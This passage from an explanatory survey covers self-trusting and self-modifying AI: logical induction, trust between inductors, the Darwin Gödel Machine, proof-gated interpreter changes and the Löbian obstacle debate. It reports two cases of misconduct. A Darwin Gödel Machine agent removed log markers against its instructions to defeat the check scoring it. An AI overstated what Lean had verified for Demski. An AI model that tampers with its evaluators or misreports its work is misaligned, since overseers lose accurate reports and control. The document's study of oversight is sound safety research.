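The result also concerns only averages. An agent that makes a serious error at rounds 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on would satisfy the theorem. It makes 100 errors over the first 10,000 rounds, a rate of 1 per cent, and the rate continues to fall towards zero although the errors never stop. The theorem therefore allows a serious error in the round when the agent considers an irreversible rewrite.

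A further difficulty is that the note compares "rewrite myself" with "stay as I am" by evaluating both the earlier and the later decision at the prices of a single round. The agent improves from one round to the next, but within a round its later decision uses no thinking that its earlier one lacked. The note therefore doesn't have to assume that the agent trusts its own future estimates, but it leaves out the most important feature of a Vingean successor, having thought about things its parent has not.

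The note's main theorem also assumes that the agent's likely response to one observation does not depend on its response to another. The note offers two ways to avoid this assumption. The agent can settle for a policy whose action is the best match for every response it might make elsewhere, though it may then miss a better policy overall. Or it can commit to trying every pair of actions infinitely often, but more and more rarely. The robot would not have to rewire itself to do this, because pretending to rewire and then taking the bridge would show what real rewiring is worth. This exploration only works if the same choice recurs with the same average rewards, and if no option does irreparable damage the first time it is tried.

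The note acknowledges that its proof depends on the agent and its successor using the same inductor. If the successor has its own inductor, there are two sets of prices, and comparing "rewrite myself" with "stay as I am" would need a new argument.

### One inductor for people and another for AI

Demski has since turned to the model with one inductor for human progress and another for AI progress. In an older description of his research programme at MATS, he starts from an agent that trusts itself and asks applicants for familiarity with UDT ahead of logical induction. In the newer description, he has given perfecting decision theory a lower priority so that he can model something slightly closer to what happens at leading AI companies. Both inductors in the new model act on their current beliefs.

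He has worked on this with Anson Berns. They start from *Deference Done Better*, a 2021 philosophy paper about when to defer to an expert, as Demski explains in *what comes with cheap math*, a post from around the middle of 2026. The paper's central condition is total trust. A person totally trusts an expert if, for every uncertain quantity X and every threshold t, learning that the expert expects X to be at least t would lead the person to expect X to be at least t too. Someone who trusts an expert in this way and shares the expert's goals never expects to lose by letting the expert decide.

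The self-trust theorem of 2016 has nearly the same form, but it covers only an inductor's own later prices. Total trust may or may not hold between two different inductors, so Demski uses it as a test of whether the AI deserves trust. He and Berns have applied the test to specific proposals for building a trustworthy AI, with Demski concentrating on positive results and Berns on negative ones.

*A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (2025), which Demski cites as developing the 2021 results further, shows that trusting an expert's beliefs is not enough to justify trusting its decisions when its values differ from one's own. Suppose a project will gain 10 units if it succeeds and lose 10 if it fails, and people give it an even chance. An AI will study the project and put the chance of success at either 0.9 or 0.1, and people totally trust its estimates.

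- If the AI shares their goals, it goes ahead only at 0.9. Half the time it does so and gains 8 on average, so handing over the decision is worth 4.
- If it cares about successes and not at all about losses, it always goes ahead, and handing over the decision is worth nothing.
- If it prefers failure, it goes ahead only at 0.1, and handing over the decision is worth −4.

The paper therefore examines when an AI's values are close enough to ours for its better knowledge to outweigh the difference. It criticises earlier economic models of delegation for assuming that people know how the AI's goals differ from their own.

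Demski lists several gaps between the two-inductor model and reality. The model leaves out updatelessness, so it loses the benefits his earlier theorems were meant to secure. It also leaves out self-fulfilling prophecies, such as an AI's forecast that comes true because people act on it. And it covers only what an AI should aim at, not whether training would produce an AI with that aim.

### Proofs written with AI

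Demski and Berns did most of this work with the help of an AI model. Demski had earlier thought such models worse than useless for tiling research, because they produced answers that looked good at the expense of being correct. In notes he posted to GitHub, abramdemski (2025) describes testing how far Anthropic's Claude 4 could help him fill in the details of a theorem about agents that communicate with their later selves. He began with a rough proof sketch of his own that turned out to be wrong, and restarted the formal version several times.

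By the time of *what comes with cheap math*, he thought that Claude Opus 4.8 had passed "some sort of tipping point", because he could now keep making progress with it. He asked it to check everything in Lean, a language in which a computer verifies each step of a proof. He had not read the Lean proofs, or even the theorem statements, but he questioned the AI about whether they matched its English explanations. Several times this revealed large gaps between what the AI had claimed and what Lean had verified, and he expected more remained.

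Lean rejects invalid steps, but a proof can still succeed because someone added a convenient assumption. Lean also doesn't check whether a model of trust resembles anything in the world. A Lean version of *Tiling Without Omniscience* could pass if it defined the agent's shortfall and its undervaluing of its own choice as the same number, and a person would have to notice that they differ.

Demski did not know whether AI had sped up the work. He released a folder of AI chats, summaries and recorded meetings with the post, and warned that some of it was probably worthless. He was rewriting the results by hand to make sure he understood them, and expected a rough draft to take at least another couple of weeks.

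## Self-improving systems that test instead of prove, 2025 and 2026

While Demski and others were working on theorems about trust, other researchers built programs that rewrite themselves and used tests to decide which rewrites to keep. These programs don't run into Löb's theorem, because they don't have to prove anything about their successors. But a new version may still behave in ways neither its parent nor its builders can foresee, so trust in it has to rest on the tests.

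### The Darwin Gödel Machine

*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) introduced an agent that judges changes to its own code by benchmark scores instead of the proofs that Schmidhuber's Gödel machine required. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, lists it among the agents that rewrite their own code.

It improves a coding agent, which consists of a language model and a harness, the code that gives the model its instructions and its tools for reading and editing files. Only the harness changes. The machine repeats the following steps.

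1. It keeps an archive of agents, which starts with a single one.
2. It picks a parent from the archive, favouring agents that score well and have produced few children.
3. A language model reads the record of a task the parent failed and suggests an improvement. The parent then makes the change in a copy of its own code.
4. The new agent attempts tasks from a coding benchmark. If it can still edit code, it joins the archive with its score, even if it did worse than its parent.

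The machine keeps weaker agents because a change that lowers the score may lead to a better version later. Over 80 rounds, the best agent's score rose from 20.0 to 50.0 per cent on SWE-bench, a set of real bug reports from software projects. On Polyglot, a set of programming exercises in several languages, it rose from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent. The changes included better tools for editing files. Much of the gain remained when Zhang and colleagues put a different language model into the improved agent.

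The design assumes that agents that do better on the benchmark are also better at rewriting themselves, since both are programming tasks. An outer program that the agents cannot modify manages the archive, picks the parents and runs the tests. No agent has to trust its successor, because the parent doesn't decide whether to keep its child, but the builders have to trust the outer program and its tests.

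In a separate experiment, Zhang and colleagues tried to use the machine to stop its agents from sometimes falsely claiming to have used a tool, such as one that runs tests. The researchers scored the agents with a check that relied on special markers in the log of tool use. One agent removed the markers, against its instructions, and got a perfect score because the check could no longer detect false claims.

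### What a passed test establishes

If a successor would fail in 1.5 per cent of the situations it will face, it has only about a 5 per cent chance of passing 200 tests drawn at random from those situations. Testers who see it pass all 200 can therefore be fairly confident that its failure rate is below 1.5 per cent. They don't need to know how the successor works or what it will do in any particular case, so this kind of trust is consistent with the Vingean principle.

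However, the conclusion holds only for situations like those in the sample. A high score on bug reports is weak evidence of how an agent would run a payroll system, or of what it would do if it could edit its own tests. A successor that could tell a test from ordinary use might also behave well only during the test.

The top score among many candidates tends to overstate that candidate's ability. Suppose 80 agents are equally good, and each has an even chance of solving each of 200 tasks. The highest score will average nearly 59 per cent, although every agent's true rate is 50. The Darwin Gödel Machine's gain on SWE-bench is too large to explain this way, but a small gain might need to be confirmed on new tasks.

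Testing gets harder when the successor becomes more capable than the people who write the tests. Once every agent gets full marks, the benchmark cannot show which is best, and making a harder one requires a reliable way to recognise good answers. Deep Blue's play was easy to judge, because anyone who knows the rules of chess can tell who won a game, even if they could not have found the moves. A system that proposes research projects is much harder to judge, because the value of a project may not be clear for years.

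Chen and colleagues rank the signals that systems use to judge their own improvement, from formal verifiers at the top to a system's unaided self-assessment at the bottom. Across the literature, they find that researchers have demonstrated stronger improvement where the signal is stronger. Models that train on their own output do well in code and mathematics, where a computer can check answers, and less well elsewhere. A model that supplies its own rewards tends to learn to exploit flaws in its own judgement.

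### How much of the building AI does

According to a survey by Chen and colleagues, Anthropic reported that its model Claude was writing over 80 per cent of the code merged into the company's software as of May 2026. The figure doesn't measure Claude's share of the research, and Anthropic said that choosing which problems to work on was still a bottleneck. Chen and colleagues say they use the essay containing the figure to frame their survey, not as evidence. They also point out that outsiders can see only what leading AI companies choose to publish.

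Their survey classifies systems by who or what checks the improvement. A person may review each change, as in AI-assisted coding, or an automatic signal may select changes while people audit the results and decide what to deploy. In a closed loop, the system generates, checks and applies its own changes without human review. Nearly all the papers in the survey stop short of a closed loop. According to the survey, the greatest risk comes from closed loops that also modify their own evaluators.

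As long as people review the changes, they have to decide whether to trust a successor they cannot fully predict. Löb's theorem doesn't apply to their decision, because they are not trying to prove their own reasoning sound. But if AI writes most of the code, reviewers judge much more code than they write, and they may come to rely on tests the AI also wrote.

### Changes that carry their own proofs

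Amin's 2026 proposal would bring proof back into self-modification. It starts from reflective programming languages, in which a program can change its interpreter, the program that carries out its instructions. In a reflective tower, a second interpreter runs the first, a third runs the second, and so on, and programs can change the levels above them.

Researchers built several such languages from the 1980s onward but found them very hard to reason about. Amin cites a result by Mitchell Wand that explains why in one setting. If programs can inspect everything about one another, two pieces of code are interchangeable only if they are identical except for their variable names, so even an otherwise harmless simplification could change the behaviour of a program that examines the code.

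Amin's remedy has three parts: the system to be modified, a proposer that suggests changes, and a gate that accepts or rejects them. The proposer can be a person, a language model or a search program, and nobody has to trust it. Like the suggester in the 2014 design, it must supply evidence with each suggestion. In Amin's main example, the evidence is a proof in Lean, and a small program called Lean's kernel checks whether the proof is valid.

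The proof has to show that the modified interpreter is a conservative extension of the old one. Roughly, it may give results for programs that previously had none, but it must not change existing results. In the example's language, (+ 1 2) applies addition to 1 and 2 and gives 3, while (2 3 4) has no ordinary meaning because 2 is not a function. One proposal makes a number in first place multiply whatever follows it, so that (2 3 4) gives 24. The gate accepts this change because it comes with a valid proof that existing results stay the same. Another proposal would double every numerical result, so (+ 1 2) would give 6. No such proof exists for this change, and the gate rejects it before it takes effect.

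If each version preserves the results of the one before, the thousandth version still preserves those of the first. People can know this without predicting any of the changes in between, so this property tiles.

Löb's theorem doesn't prevent this, although Amin doesn't discuss the theorem. The parent in the 2013 work had to show that whatever its child proved safe would be safe, because the child would check its own later actions. Here, each proof concerns one change whose code is already available, and Lean's kernel, rather than the modified interpreter, checks the next change. The argument assumes that Lean is sound, but people can accept this from outside without Lean having to prove it.

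The drawback is that the system cannot justify replacing Lean with a stronger logic, because by Gödel's theorem it could not prove in Lean that the stronger logic is sound. It could justify a faster checker for the same logic, as Milawa had shown.

Amin lets the system change a gate's rules if the gate one level up approves. If the upper gate allows the lower one to relax its rule, the original guarantee may no longer hold. This moves the question of trust up a level, and there must still be a gate whose approval is final. Amin lists the proof theory of repeated reflection as an open question and cites Solomon Feferman's 1962 work on sequences of theories in which each theory adds trust in the ones before it. The theories T+1, T+2 and so on form such a sequence.

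Conservative extension is also a limited kind of safety. An interpreter that added the numbers in (2 3 4) to get 9 would also pass, because the rule doesn't test whether new behaviour is desirable. And if the old interpreter gave a wrong answer, the rule would forbid correcting it. For an agent built around a language model, nobody has a comparably precise definition of safe behaviour to use instead. Amin's scheme also allows weaker evidence, such as a record of how a program behaved in a sandbox. The Darwin Gödel Machine would fit the scheme with a benchmark score as the evidence, but a score gives no guarantee that lasts through a thousand changes.

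### Whether the problem matters

Researchers were already arguing in 2013 about whether self-improving systems would need a solution to the Löbian obstacle. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff had said that they didn't expect the obstacle to block AI. Luke Muehlhauser, then MIRI's director, argued that year in a post titled *The Inefficiency of Theoretical Discovery* that important theoretical ideas are often discovered later than they could have been. He cited as an example Christiano's work on probabilities that describe themselves.

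Jacob Steinhardt, a graduate student who had worked on AI and program verification, replied that MIRI had oversold this result. He doubted that the Löbian obstacle would matter, because humans predict their own future behaviour without running into it and he saw no reason why AI systems should be different. His second reason was that engineers routinely prove facts about programs, even though no method can settle such questions for every possible program.

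Christiano agreed that Muehlhauser had overstated the importance of his result but thought Steinhardt had missed the point. He argued that nobody had a formal account of reasoning like "my decisions are good because my beliefs correspond to reality", and that even if humans can reason this way, that doesn't explain how they do it. Another participant answered that AI systems could make rough probabilistic predictions, as people do, without such an account. Steinhardt clarified that he found it strange to start from Löb's theorem, because human reasoning seemed far from reaching the limits it sets.

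Fallenstein replied with a thought experiment in which someone copies Steinhardt's brain into a computer, and the copy tries to become superintelligent while keeping its values. To do this, the copy has to make billions of changes to itself, most of them small, and it judges the safety of each by careful but imperfect human reasoning. Fallenstein expected the copy either to end up with different values or to stop working, unless it realised that it could not be confident enough and gave up most of the changes. Formal proof was the only way Fallenstein knew to get enough confidence in most of them.

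To have a 99 per cent chance of making a billion changes without a disastrous one, the copy would need the risk from each to be about one in 100 billion. Establishing that by testing alone, with the same 95 per cent confidence as before, would take about 300 billion successful tests in a row for each change. These figures assume that every mistake is irreversible. The Darwin Gödel Machine keeps its earlier agents, so it can recover from a bad rewrite as long as the outer program detects it and the agent hasn't done lasting damage.

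Steinhardt thought an AI could get proofs without relying on general trust in its successors, by choosing successors that are easy to analyse. It could divide the possible states of the world into a finite number of groups and record every transition that might happen between them. A computer could then check this simplified model completely. If the model contained no route to a bad outcome, the real system would have none either.

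According to Fallenstein, Steinhardt's method would work for a program whose behaviour the AI can analyse directly, but not for a long line of successors. The first AI cannot examine the millionth, because the millionth's immediate predecessor will have designed it using principles that the first doesn't understand. The first AI therefore has to rely on a general argument that each AI builds only safe successors, and that argument runs into the Löbian obstacle. The method also seems to require each successor to stay simple enough for its parent to analyse, which would limit how far the successor could improve.

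Steinhardt objected that MIRI had given no concrete example of the obstacle, and that the examples from his own experience pointed the other way. Fallenstein could offer simplified models in which the obstacle arose, but could not describe a realistic general AI that would face it, because nobody could yet describe a realistic general AI. Fallenstein asked whether Steinhardt expected some form of reasoning to be both closer to human reasoning than to logic and safe enough for self-modification, and Steinhardt essentially agreed. Fallenstein thought such reasoning was possible but not very likely.

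Steinhardt said that people predict well despite past mistakes, and that an agent would probably not last long if one wrong prediction could badly disrupt it. Another participant answered that a mistake in self-modification can affect every later decision, rather than just one, so a self-modifying AI would need much more reliable predictions. One critic of MIRI said that a self-modifying system didn't need proofs, because it could run its proposed successors in simulation and compare their behaviour. The Darwin Gödel Machine later did something similar with benchmarks.

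The Darwin Gödel Machine's results support Steinhardt's view that systems can usefully modify themselves without solving the Löbian obstacle. But they don't settle his disagreement with Fallenstein, who was concerned with billions of changes by a system that would eventually be much smarter than its builders, while the Darwin Gödel Machine made 80 rounds of changes in a sandbox under human oversight.

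### A fixed top level

A commenter on *Seeking Collaborators* suggested in 2024 that researchers could avoid much of the difficulty by assuming a "fixed meta level". The AI could change much about itself, but not its learning algorithm. If that algorithm were general enough, the AI could still become very powerful, and its good properties might be easier to establish. The commenter thought current deep learning already worked this way, since training changes a network's parameters while people choose the training procedure.

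Demski agreed that the Löbian approach was no longer the best, but he didn't accept that a fixed level would be enough. He wanted to prove that the whole system has certain safety properties and keeps them when it modifies itself, and to check what happens when the assumptions are only roughly true. He asked how anyone could be confident that a system with an unknown learned algorithm would not improve itself fully. The commenter hoped to find arguments about what such a system would converge to as it learned. Demski answered that interesting systems would take too long to converge. In the meantime, training might produce agents inside the system with their own views about self-improvement, and researchers don't know how to rule this out.

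The commenter replied that a good enough argument for the system's safety would also show that any such inner agents were too limited to improve themselves in this way, but thought people were unlikely to learn within two decades how to design suitable training. With a fixed level, then, researchers would not have to prove that the learning algorithm preserves itself, but they would still have to understand what it produces.

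Another commenter suggested studying self-modification on a very small scale, by taking a program that plays noughts and crosses perfectly and altering it slightly so that it sometimes loses. If the altered program could reason well enough about its own code, it should try to turn itself back into the original. Researchers could then make the difference between the two programs larger. This would test whether a program can recognise a better version of itself, which the tiling theorems of 2025 don't address. But noughts and crosses is simple enough for the program to check every possible game. Testing Vingean reflection would require a game in which the program could not work out the better player's moves.

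The Darwin Gödel Machine shows a more immediate weakness of a fixed level. The agent that removed the markers changed the log used by the check that scored it, but left the check itself and the outer program unchanged. A fixed level is reliable only if it receives accurate information about the levels below, and an agent that can rewrite itself may be able to alter that information. If an AI also writes the code for training and testing its successors, people have to make sure that the level that is supposed to be fixed stays fixed.
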